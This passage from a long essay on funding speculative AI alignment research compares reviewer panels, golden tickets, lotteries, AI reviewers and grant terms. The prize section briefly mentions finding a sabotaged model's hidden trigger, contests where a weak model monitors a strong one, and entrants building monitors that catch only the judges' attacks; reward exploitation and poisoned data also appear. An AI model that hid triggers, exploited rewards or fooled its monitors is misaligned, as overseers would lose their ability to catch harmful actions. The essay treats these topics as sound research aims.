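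Baig and colleagues also analysed transcripts of the conversations to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A funder can easily fix both by having reviewers talk to each other, or to the applicant, before they finish scoring. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. More careful reading won't settle these disagreements, which probably matter more for speculative agendas because nobody has tested their central assumptions.

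A funder could give more weight to confident scores, as Baig and colleagues do. This could backfire for speculative work, because careful reviewers will rarely feel confident about it. The funder would then be relying on the agenda's committed supporters and opponents.

### How well scores predict results

Reviewers who disagree can still be useful if their combined scores predict which projects will succeed, but the evidence that they do is weak. A study of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute found a 52% chance that reviewers had ranked a grant that led to a highly cited paper above one that didn't. Another study, at a biological-sciences funder, found a moderate correlation between scores and later citations. A review of 105 studies concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of performance.

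Most of these studies make reviewers look worse than they are, because funders score every application but usually see results only for the ones they funded, which all scored well. Studying only professional basketball players would understate the value of height in the same way. Suppose scores and results have a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants, and both follow a bell curve. If the funder supports only the top-scoring tenth, the correlation among the funded projects falls to about 0.23, even though the reviewers did a reasonable job of rejecting weak proposals.

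Funders sometimes support a few low-scoring proposals, but they choose them for a reason, so the results don't show how typical rejected proposals would have done. An American stimulus law allowed a better comparison by letting the same heart institute fund 165 projects below its usual cut-off, alongside 458 above it. The projects below the cut-off got smaller budgets and less time, yet had about the same citation impact per dollar. This suggests that reviewers' rankings carry little information near the cut-off, but it doesn't show that the worst applications would have done as well as the best.

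### One person's discretion

Some funders avoid the problems of panels by letting one person choose. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, programme directors read outside reviews but don't have to follow them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that these directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. According to Wang, they found no significant decline in the projects' short-term performance.

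This suggests that a director can choose more unusual projects than a panel would without an obvious drop in quality. But short-term performance is easier to judge in energy technology than in alignment theory. ARPA-E's directors can also end a project that goes badly, while a regrantor who makes a one-off grant to an independent researcher usually has much less control.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave its staff even more freedom. From 1990 to 2006, its programme of small grants for exploratory research, known as SGER, let programme directors fund risky work without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander evaluated the programme and found it highly successful at producing transformative science. Yet the directors routinely spent only a small percentage of the money available.

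Franzoni and Veugelers take this as a sign that the directors were reluctant to take risks, but the directors may also have found few proposals they liked. Either way, the programme's success is hard to extrapolate to a larger budget. A director who makes only a few risky grants will probably pick the most convincing ones, so the success rate could fall if the director had to spend ten times as much.

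Giving grantmakers permission to take risks may not be enough to get speculative alignment work funded, because they have to explain a strange agenda that fails, while nobody notices one they rejected. An alignment funder could set an expected level of spending on speculative work and ask grantmakers who fall far short of it to explain why. "None of the proposals was good enough" is an acceptable explanation, as long as someone occasionally reads a few of the proposals to check.

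### Golden tickets

A golden ticket is a compromise between a panel and an individual. The panel decides as usual, but each reviewer can once per round fund a proposal that the others would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the NSF proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. Reviewers would have many chances to use one. In part of a Swiss funding call, at least one reviewer voted above the cut-off for 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals.

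The argument for golden tickets is that averaging a panel's scores hides what a lone supporter knows. Thomas Feliciani and colleagues simulated panels in 2026, and Franzoni and Veugelers conclude from the simulations that golden tickets may help funders avoid penalising breakthrough research. That fits the Novo Nordisk Foundation's experience, where the penalty on novel proposals appeared only after panels met. But the results of these simulations depend on what their designers assumed about reviewers, and they can't show whether real lone supporters are usually right.

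Wang tested that with real scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones a funder with a few extra places should choose. He ranked the papers in several ways, took the top of each list, and checked how often other researchers cited those papers over the next two years. The table shows the results when the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted that year. A gain of 5 means the chosen papers ranked on average 5 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from the rejected papers.

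| How to choose the extra papers | Gain over a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers by average score beat choosing papers with a lone supporter by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Papers with a lone supporter did about as well as papers drawn at random.

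Wang's measure of lone support makes the gap look more damaging to golden tickets than it is. He took the difference between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, then removed whatever the average score could explain. But reviewers with a golden ticket would probably pick their favourite among the rejected proposals, and other reviewers would often have liked it a little too. Choosing by the highest single score is closer to this, and it did nearly as well as choosing by the average.

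Still, the highest score seems to have worked at ICLR only because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score was no better than a random draw. He also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The papers with such a reviewer received almost the same number of citations as those without.

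However, citations are a poor measure of whether a golden ticket has served its purpose. A funder uses one in the hope of a rare, very large success, which would barely change an average of percentiles. Replacing one ordinary paper in a set of 100 with the most cited paper of the year would raise the average by only about half a percentile point. Two years is also a short time, since novel papers tend to collect citations slowly. Wang couldn't find citation records for about 30% of the papers. And a highly cited machine learning paper may do nothing for safety.

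This test differs from a real golden ticket in two further ways. ICLR's reviewers read finished papers, so they had results to judge, while a panel reading a speculative proposal has none. They also never had to choose one paper for their only ticket, and someone making that choice might draw on knowledge that a score from 1 to 10 leaves out. Villum Fonden could test this with its own records, but the published study of its programme relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees see risk.

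Disagreement among reviewers is a doubtful sign of novelty, though some supporters of golden tickets also assume it is one. A study of 49 journals found about as much disagreement over conventional papers as over novel ones, and the Harvard experiment on grant proposals found much the same. In a separate experiment, reviewers did disagree more about riskier proposals. A funder who wants novel work should therefore look for novelty directly rather than rely on split votes.

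A funder that likes golden tickets should compare them with spending the same money on the next proposals down the ranked list. It could fund some of each for a few rounds. It should also ask anyone who uses a ticket to write down what the other reviewers missed, because in a field as small as alignment, a reviewer may otherwise be tempted to use it on a friend's project or a favourite agenda.

### Partial lotteries

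If reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near the cut-off, a funder can choose among them at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove proposals below a quality bar. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses this kind of ballot for one of its schemes, and the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy have also used random draws, in some cases only to break ties. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the ballot by about two to one. Scientists in another survey rejected pure lotteries but accepted a draw after peer review.

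There is much less evidence on whether lotteries lead to better research. Franzoni and Veugelers say the effects of lotteries are still being tested, and the simulations suggest that they help novel work only in some cases. The indirect evidence mostly supports using them only for proposals near the funding cut-off. The heart institute's extra grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as the grants that met its usual cut-off, so a draw near the cut-off might have sacrificed little impact. Wang's results count against a wider draw, since choosing rejected papers by average score clearly beat choosing from all of them at random. But his draw had no quality bar, so it isn't a fair test of the lotteries that funders run.

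Lotteries may also save less work than expected. Bornmann and Schweiger cite an estimate that applicants bear about 85% of the cost of a grant competition, while making the decisions accounts for only 10%. A funder that replaces its final meeting with a draw saves part of that 10%. To save much more, it would have to ask for shorter proposals.

Bornmann and Schweiger suggest another version, in which researchers submit a detailed study plan to a journal and the funder picks by lottery from the plans the journal accepts. They hope reviewers who judge only the method will worry less about wasting money on risky ideas. This could work for an alignment experiment with a clear prediction, such as a test of which goals a small network will acquire. It is much less suitable for early conceptual research, such as trying to work out what a goal is.

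The main problem with a lottery for speculative agendas is the stage at which the draw happens. The Alignment Project rejected about 700 proposals at its first screening and only about 40 after that. A lottery among the 101 shortlisted proposals would not have helped the 700 rejected at the first screening. To help speculative work, a funder would need to hold the draw earlier and set a low entry requirement that doesn't depend on reviewers finding the idea plausible. It could require a coherent central concept and an inexpensive test of the weakest step, then draw among the proposals that qualify and give each winner a small grant to run the test.

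Unlike the other rules, a lottery lets the funder learn what its money achieved by later comparing winners with losers. The two groups should be similar on average because chance decides who wins. The comparison will be rough if there are only a few dozen proposals, and the funder has to keep following the losers.

### How alignment funders decide

Alignment funders already use several of these rules. The Alignment Project, whose expert reviewers and moderation board are appointed by AISI, is the closest to a traditional panel. The Long-Term Future Fund has relied on average scores. One fund manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, others may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold. The threshold was between 2 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. At 2.9, an application with two scorers passes if one gives the maximum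 of 5 and the other gives 1, but fails if the other gives 0, so a lone supporter often can't get a grant approved.

Each of Manifund's regrantors can make a grant without persuading anyone else, which gives an unusual applicant several separate chances. But regrantors usually have small budgets, so regranting works better for starting an agenda than for sustaining it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software to combine the judgements of its temporary grantmakers. SFF and a programme called Lightspeed Grants have distributed more than $100 million using this software. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, worked on the software and now offers a simpler version to any donor through Lightcone Commons.

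On Lightcone Commons, evaluators recommend grants, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust, if any. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, even one that hasn't applied. Before committing money, donors can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations, and can simulate where their money would go. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, donors giving $3 million and $1 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project.

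This design is promising for speculative agendas because a proposal needs only one evaluator who likes it and one donor who trusts that evaluator. It also records the evaluators' arguments, so donors can check later whose recommendations turned out well.

One possible weakness is that evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors assign to them. This rewards evaluators for being convincing even when they're wrong, and in alignment it may take years to find out who was right. Donors who read everyone's evaluations before deciding may also end up choosing the same few projects. Lightcone Commons could reduce this risk by having evaluators record their first scores before they see anyone else's.

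### Who is qualified to judge

All of these rules need someone who understands the proposal. In Braun's LessWrong thread about research ambition, one commenter guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate a typical ambitious proposal, and said these people often have strong opinions that count against it and other work they would rather do. The 10 to 20 people the commenter most wanted to evaluate proposals were also the people they wanted doing everything else. The commenter had been around a lot of grantmaking but hadn't taken part in a decision on this kind of project.

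Braun thought the shortage of expert advice was partly due to funders not asking for it. He said leading interpretability researchers get far fewer questions about funding proposals than they could handle, and he expected the same in other areas. If he is right, a funder could quickly get better advice by paying specialists for a few hours of their time. This is probably easier for interpretability, which has hundreds of researchers, than for an agenda with only three researchers.

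In a very small agenda, almost everyone who understands a proposal is either a colleague of the applicant or a critic of the approach, so excluding anyone with a stake could leave no qualified reviewers. It makes more sense to ask specialists narrow questions and let someone else decide. For the learning-theoretic agenda, a supporter can explain which theorem would matter most and why, and a critic can identify the assumption most likely to fail. A grantmaker with no stake in either side can then check whether the supporter has an answer to the critic. Neither specialist should give an overall score, because their loyalties would bias that judgment the most.

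Deferring to experts is a problem when the funder can't tell which experts are good. Some alignment researchers worry that if most people in a field do work of little value, a funder who asks a typical expert will get advice that reflects the typical expert's standards. Others reply that many grantmakers already go by superficial signs, so spreading money more evenly might not be much worse. This reply is close to an argument for a lottery, but neither side has measured how well grantmakers choose.

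### Written rubrics

Critics also complain that alignment funders rarely publish the criteria behind their decisions. One critic, who ran an AI policy group that several funders had turned down, argued in 2025 that this lets grantmakers favour whatever feels familiar. He wanted funders to publish scoring rubrics, as many traditional foundations do, but let staff overrule the scores if they explained why. The rejection letters he received contained no scores and only brief, vague reasons.

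One grantmaker who replied to him worried that groups would chase the score, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another said his fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no single set of criteria to publish. A third had come to think that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement.

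The critic's argument works well for policy groups that do similar work, where a funder can count meetings or laws. Rubrics are harder to write for a new research agenda, and they don't seem to produce agreement by themselves. Baig and colleagues' researchers all scored with the same written rubric but agreed only 53% of the time at first. A detailed rubric could also hurt speculative work if it gives most of the points for feasibility and past results.

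A short form that scores value and probability separately would be useful, especially if reviewers also had to write down their main objection. Applicants would learn from these objections too. A fund whose staff have different principles could publish each person's principles.

### AI reviewers

AI models could in principle solve the shortage of judges, since they can read hundreds of proposals in a day. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to find out how well models judge safety research. They selected 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher had a strong and confident preference after discussion, and asked models to predict which proposal the researcher preferred. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. The other models' scores were too close to 50% to distinguish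 from guessing.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, but with only 92 pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Of the models tested this way, it was the only one that gained from extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring one at a time.

Some of the models' mistakes have simple causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. A funder that uses models should therefore show them each pair in both orders and be careful about including its own call for proposals in the prompt.

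In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, readers thought the comparison with humans was unfair. One pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before giving their final answers, while the models had not. The TASTE team accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader objected that neither side had enough time and that the models couldn't search the web. Models with better tools, or several models arguing with each other, might do better.

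A more serious limitation for speculative agendas is that TASTE measures agreement with experts. If experts share a prejudice against some kind of work, a model that scored 100% would share it too. TASTE also includes only proposals for experiments, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can judge agent foundations. Before trusting a model to judge theory, a funder could test it on old proposals whose results are now known but weren't in its training data.

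Models may be more useful as advisers than as judges. Before anyone makes a decision, a funder could ask a model to suggest a cheaper test of a proposal's weakest step. Models could also look for related work and point out passages that a reviewer seems to have misread. Such misreadings were among the causes of disagreement in TASTE. A human can check these suggestions fairly quickly, whereas a bare score of 3 out of 5 is almost impossible to check.

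### Matching the rule to the proposal

A funder can use different rules for different proposals. The choice depends mostly on how many people can judge the proposal, how much their blind spots are likely to overlap, and how serious a mistake would be.

| Rule | Proposals it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average of about four independent scores | Work in established agendas, which many people can judge | Reviewers share a prejudice, and the average keeps it |
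| One person's discretion | Small first grants for unusual ideas, especially when time is short | The person spends too little, or favours friends |
| Specialists answer narrow questions and a neutral grantmaker decides | Large grants to speculative agendas that few people understand | The grantmaker can't follow the specialists' arguments |
| Golden ticket | Unusual proposals where one reviewer knows the area much better than the rest of the panel | The ticket does no better than funding the next proposal on the list |
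| Partial lottery | Proposals of similar cost that reviewers have checked but can't rank | The first screen has already removed the speculative ones |
| AI reviewer, as an adviser only | Any proposal that needs a check for errors, related work or a cheaper test | Staff start treating the model's overall score as a decision |

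## Setting the size, length and freedom of a grant

A researcher who wins a grant for a speculative idea may still spend the money on something safer, especially if the next grant depends on quick results. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. He had strong evidence within four years, the NIH renewed his grant, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He has said that his NIH funding would have ended if the evidence had come too late.

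In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009; journal version 2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether different grant terms would lead more scientists to take gambles like this. Their study is probably the best-known evidence on how grant terms affect research.

### The Howard Hughes study

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research organisation, supports leading biologists on unusually generous terms. Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with scientists who relied mainly on the NIH's R01 grants.

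| Term | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically three to five years | Usually five years, and normally renewed at least once |
| What reviewers choose | A project with planned experiments | A scientist, who may change direction |
| First renewal | As strict as any later one | Lenient |
| After a refusal | The money stops | Support continues for two years while it winds down |
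| Feedback | Some, of uneven quality | Detailed, from eminent scientists |

HHMI seems to have been as lenient as it said. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second. A scientist's output predicted the second decision but not the first. HHMI also asked investigators to submit only their five best papers from the previous five years. The typical investigator had published 25 in that time.

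The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group started with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. These prizes were small and ran out after a few years, so the winners still needed NIH grants. Before their appointment, the HHMI investigators had an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore dropped 49 scientists who had no reasonable counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

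An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by an estimated 97%. The estimated number of flops also rose by about a third. The study defined a flop as a paper that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

The evidence on novelty is more modest. The investigators' papers had slightly newer keywords than the prize winners' papers, and a wider range of journals cited them. The investigators also moved a little further from their old topics. In their later papers, 8.5% of the keywords had appeared in their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners.

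The two groups' output stayed close for three years after the appointments and began to diverge only after four or five. A funder that judged HHMI's terms after three years would have concluded that they made no difference.

### Selection, money and prestige

The most serious doubt is whether HHMI changed what its investigators did or chose people who would have done well anyway. Its judges looked closely at each candidate's record and plans, but Azoulay and colleagues could adjust only for things they could measure, such as papers, NIH funding and type of laboratory. These explained about 16% of the variation in whom HHMI chose. An essay on the science blog Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers. Some managers with an excellent five-year record are skilled and others were lucky, and they look the same until the lucky ones' results worsen. The prize winners' output of top papers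 later declined, as this explanation would predict.

Azoulay and colleagues concede that the judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out. They doubt it, partly because both groups had worked on similarly novel topics beforehand and similar juries had chosen both groups.

They also argue that selection doesn't easily explain the extra flops, since a jury that merely picked the best scientists shouldn't end up with more failures. But the study counted flops instead of measuring their share of all papers, which weakens this argument. Under one of the same weighting methods, investigators published about 26% more papers in total and had about 31% more flops, so most of the increase in flops could come from publishing more.

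Nintil also finds the 97% figure suspiciously large. A simpler before-and-after comparison, without the weighting, gives 44%. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the larger estimate because HHMI investigators were unusually productive just before their appointment, which can distort a simple comparison. But the larger estimate's standard error implies a 95% range from about 23% to 215%, which is too wide to really establish that HHMI doubled anyone's output of top papers.

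Prestige probably explains little of the difference. Azoulay and two other colleagues found that an HHMI appointment only modestly increased citations to papers the scientist had already written. Money is harder to rule out as an explanation, because HHMI's budgets were lavish and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the programme might not work as well on a larger scale, because it accepted only exceptional scientists and its feedback required a lot of eminent reviewers' time.

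The NIH Director's Pioneer Award is a five-year grant of this kind. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 winners in which experts rated their work well above that of matched R01 holders. Yet spending the same money on ordinary R01s would have produced more total citations. The evaluation didn't compare the most-cited papers per dollar, which would matter more to a funder looking for rare, large successes. An earlier evaluation found that about 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea at least partly without the award. An alignment researcher with fewer places to apply would probably find it harder to continue without the grant.

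The HHMI study is reasonable evidence that a generous package of terms helps outstanding scientists explore, but much weaker evidence that one of those terms alone, such as a longer grant, would have the same effect.

### Why early failure has to be safe

Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study, had already developed a theoretical model of why such a package might work. In the model, someone chooses between a familiar method and an untested one, and learns from the results. The best way to encourage them to try the untested method is to tolerate early failure and reward late success.

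For example, suppose a researcher's familiar method produces a good result in half of all years. An untested method has a 25% chance of working, in which case it produces a good result every year. If it fails in the first year, the researcher goes back to the familiar method for the second. The researcher's chance of renewal depends on which results the funder counts:

| What the funder requires for renewal | Chance with the familiar method | Chance after trying the untested one |
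|---|---|---|
| A good result in year one | 50% | 25% |
| A good result in either year | 75% | 62.5% |
| A good result in year two | 50% | 62.5% |

A two-year grant gives a researcher a reason to try an untested method if the funder rewards results from the second year. The length of the grant isn't enough by itself, because a funder that counts everything produced over the two years still favours the familiar method. Rewarding second-year results also gives the researcher a reason to keep working, which a guaranteed salary alone might not.

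Researchers also have to believe the funder's promise to keep funding them after a bad first year. The funder may reasonably think by then that its money would do more good elsewhere, but if researchers expect it to stop funding them, they won't try the untested method in the first place. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed eight current and former HHMI investigators, and some had waited until their first renewal before branching out, even though HHMI openly encouraged risk. A new alignment funder should expect the same caution from its grantees.

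Manso also argues for good feedback, because it helps researchers abandon a dead end sooner. His theory has some support outside universities. Participants in laboratory experiments behaved as it predicted, and companies whose research heads had more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents. Alignment funders would find the reward for late success hardest to copy, because they may not be able to recognise a success in agent foundations even after several years.

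### Length and job security

HHMI's terms differed from the NIH's in so many ways that the study can't show how much length mattered. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effect of length by surveying 4,175 American professors. Each professor considered a hypothetical grant with a randomly assigned size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and length, from two to ten years. They then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make.

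Myers and Tham found that professors with longer grants cared less about speed, but only those with tenure became more willing to take risks. Varying a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about as much as funders usually do, changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They conclude that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for how the winners work.

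In a second exercise, professors said they would give up an average of about $57,000, or 7% of the average grant, to make a grant one year longer, so they cared far more about money than time. This figure shouldn't guide grants to independent alignment researchers, because the average professor in the survey drew only about $25,000 of a $157,000 salary from grants and could keep working after one ended. Someone living on a grant would take a large pay cut if it had to last an extra year with no extra money.

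The result about tenure is more relevant. Few alignment researchers outside universities have anything like it, so making their grants a little longer might not lead them to take more risks. The survey asked hypothetical questions, though, and only about 3% of the professors contacted completed it. But according to Ke and colleagues, the study of European Research Council applicants also found that early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, while advanced researchers showed no such difference. A large, prestigious grant may give a young scientist some of the security that tenure gives a professor. Part of the difference may also come from unsuccessful applicants moving to safer work.

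### Many small grants or a few large ones

Even if security encourages exploration, more money may not. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, found that an R01 grant benefited scientists less after the US Congress raised the NIH's budget from $23 billion to $39 billion between 1998 and 2003. He compared scientists who won their first R01 before or after the increase with similar scientists who had none. Before the increase, winners published about 2.6 times as many papers as they would have without the grant, and afterwards about 2.3 times as many. After further adjustments, the benefit of an R01 had fallen by 14% for papers, 16% for citations and 9% for novelty.

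The fall was larger among the strongest scientists. Lerchenmueller thinks they took fewer risks because good but ordinary proposals had become enough to win funding. If he is right, the wave of money from AI company shares could make alignment research less adventurous, unless funders keep asking for ambitious work. But part of the fall in papers may reflect the comparison group, which was publishing more by then. His novelty measure also gave extra weight to papers in prestigious journals, where the most novel work is less likely to appear. The size of individual grants mattered little, as an extra $100,000 a year was associated with 6% more papers and no change in novelty.

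Japanese data give some support to spreading money widely. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) studied about 180,000 grants in medicine and the life sciences that began between 1991 and 2013. They counted how often each winner's papers used emerging keywords, terms whose use was about to grow unusually fast. Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year (about $50,000 at 100 yen to the dollar), produced the most per yen.

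This comparison is biased towards small grants. Ohniwa and colleagues credited each grant with all the papers its winner published over the next six years, including work that other grants paid for. Japanese grants don't cover the lead researcher's salary, so a small one could get credit for work that depended mostly on university support. In alignment, a $50,000 grant may have to cover the researcher's living costs. People who join a growing field also use its emerging keywords, so using one doesn't show that a researcher started a new topic.

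Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, similarly found that researchers in Canada with large grants had less impact per dollar than those with small grants. Researchers with money from a second federal agency were no more productive than those without it. This is fairly good evidence against giving more and more money to a few famous researchers. It is weaker evidence about a new alignment team, which may need several salaries and a large computing budget before it can do anything useful.

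Researchers can also get money without competing for it. Many Japanese universities give their staff block funding, which they can use without proposing a particular project. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) found that high-status researchers' work was more novel when competitive grants paid for it, while work by junior researchers and women was more novel under block funding. The projects may have differed from the start, so the funding didn't necessarily cause this. Still, the finding fits the evidence that selection panels are hardest on unusual ideas from people without a strong reputation.

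An alignment funder could imitate block funding by giving an organisation money to support unknown researchers for a year or two, without approving each of their projects. The organisation would still have to choose the researchers, but it wouldn't have to guess which ideas will work before the researchers have had time to develop them.

### One-year grants and the gaps between them

Many independent alignment researchers live on personal grants of a year or less. A short grant limits the funder's loss if the work goes badly and lets the funder try more people with the same budget. But the researcher has to spend part of the year finding the next grant. Foresight Institute's call for *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, for example, gives a review time of about three months. To avoid a gap in funding, a researcher with a one-year grant would have to apply by the end of the ninth month. If choosing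 a question takes two months, the application can describe only seven months of research.

Funding gaps can harm laboratory staff even when the next grant arrives. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examined R01s that the NIH renewed but paid more than 30 days late. In laboratories with only one R01, a late payment made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. About half of the people affected seem to have left the country, and those who stayed employed in the United States earned 20% less than peers without a gap. Laboratories with more than one R01 showed no such effects.

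Funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that even a month or two is enough to lose people. The risk is probably greater in alignment, where an AI company may offer a researcher several times the pay. A funder that can't promise a second year could decide on renewal three or four months before the money runs out, or guarantee a few months' salary if it declines to renew. HHMI's two years of winding-down support would cost too much for most small funders, but three months' salary for someone on $80,000 a year costs $20,000.

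A two-year grant would be a sensible default for a speculative agenda once a cheap test or planning grant has given some reason for hope. It would let the researchers spend most of the first year on something that might fail. For an untested idea from an unknown applicant, a shorter grant is still reasonable, as long as the funder judges it by whether the applicant ran the test properly, not by whether the idea worked.

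### Where short timelines weaken the case

HHMI's advantage took four or five years to appear. If transformative AI arrives within four years, grant terms that take that long to work will do little for alignment. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 15% chance each year that transformative AI will arrive. A result due in two years then has a 72% chance of coming in time, and one due in five years has a 44% chance. The slower result would have to be about 1.6 times as valuable to justify the same spending.

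This counts against waiting five years for results, but not against job security. A researcher guaranteed two years of funding can almost immediately turn down other offers, hire an assistant and skip a grant application. The delay at HHMI may also overstate how long alignment researchers need. Some HHMI investigators switched to a new disease or laboratory animal, which can take far longer than changing a machine learning experiment. Theorists may still need years to find the right question, though they have no equipment to replace.

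A long commitment has another drawback when the field changes quickly. A five-year grant made in 2022 to improve a particular interpretability tool could have outlasted most people's interest in it. If the funder had supported the researcher instead, the researcher could have switched to a better method and kept the funding.

### People, projects and computing credits

Most funders support a mix of people and projects, though they often debate which to favor. The NIH considers applicants' records as well as their projects, and HHMI considers applicants' plans as well as their records. Nintil suggests that the choice is how much weight to give each.

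How much freedom a grant gives should depend on how likely the plan is to change. Someone building a detector for poisoned training data can describe the work in advance, so a project grant with agreed deliverables makes sense. Researchers proposing a theory of how networks acquire goals will probably discover that part of their plan is wrong, so it would be better to agree on the question and let them change the method without asking. They should still tell the funder if they abandon the question, or if the work starts to look more useful for building powerful models than for making them safe.

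Funding people rather than projects biases a funder towards researchers it already knows and trusts. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for more than 20 years, wanted his staff to visit scientists in their laboratories and build a network of candid advisers. Doing this well takes more time than alignment funders have. They could use small first grants to get to know unfamiliar researchers before offering them more freedom.

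Some funders restrict how a grant can be used by giving some or all of it as computing time. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its suggested topics, listed in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), include safeguards that survive further training and ways to predict when models will exploit flawed rewards. Foresight Institute offers computing and office space along with grants that typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. It strongly favours people who will work at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

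Computing credits help a team that already has money for salaries and needs to run large experiments, but they don't help a theorist who needs to pay rent. They may also encourage other researchers to choose questions that use a lot of computing. A funder comparing offers should therefore not count $50,000 in credits as equal to $50,000 in cash. The first tests of the theory of goals use small networks, so the two researchers' time will probably cost more than the computing.

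### Prizes

With a prize, the funder pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will achieve it. Prizes work best when a solution is much easier to check than to find. For example, a trading firm and a podcaster offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger that makes a sabotaged model misbehave. A good contest in AI control might ask entrants to use a weaker model and a fixed amount of computing to catch a strong model's harmful actions.

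Nobody can yet write a comparable test for a solution to alignment as a whole, or say which theorem in agent foundations would deserve a prize. A panel could award a prize for the best work of the past year, but it would face the same disagreements as a grant panel. Entrants may also try to pass the test without solving the problem behind it, for example by building a monitor that catches only the kinds of attack the judges use.

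The theory of goals is easier to define. Judges could train networks in secret, show entrants the early stages, and ask them to predict which goal each network will end up with. But the two researchers have only a 5% chance of success and need $400,000 to try. They would need a prize of $8 million to break even on average, and more if other teams were competing. The funder might be willing to pay that, since it values a working theory at $20 million. But the researchers would still have to find $400,000 first, with a 95% chance of getting nothing back.

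A prize alone therefore suits companies and salaried academics better than independent researchers. In Manso's terms, a prize rewards late success but offers no protection against early failure. A funder could provide both by paying the two researchers for two years and promising a smaller prize if their predictions hold on networks the researchers have never seen. It could open the same prize to anyone else with a better theory, including people who would not apply for a grant.

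## Reading early and weak results

Suppose the funder pays for a first test of the theory of how networks acquire goals, and most of the researchers' predictions about small networks come true. The funder's estimate stood at 3% after other funders had refused the proposal. How far it should rise depends on how much likelier this result is if the agenda is sound, meaning that it would succeed if funded, than if it is unsound. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

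likelihood ratio = (chance of the result if the agenda is sound) / (chance of the result if it is unsound)

The funder multiplies its odds by this ratio. A 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97. If 80% of sound agendas would pass the test and only 20% of unsound ones would, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds become 12 to 97, or 11%. A failure has a ratio of 20/80, or one quarter, and lowers the chance to 0.8%. A less informative test moves the estimate much less:

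| Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 4.4% | 2.0% |

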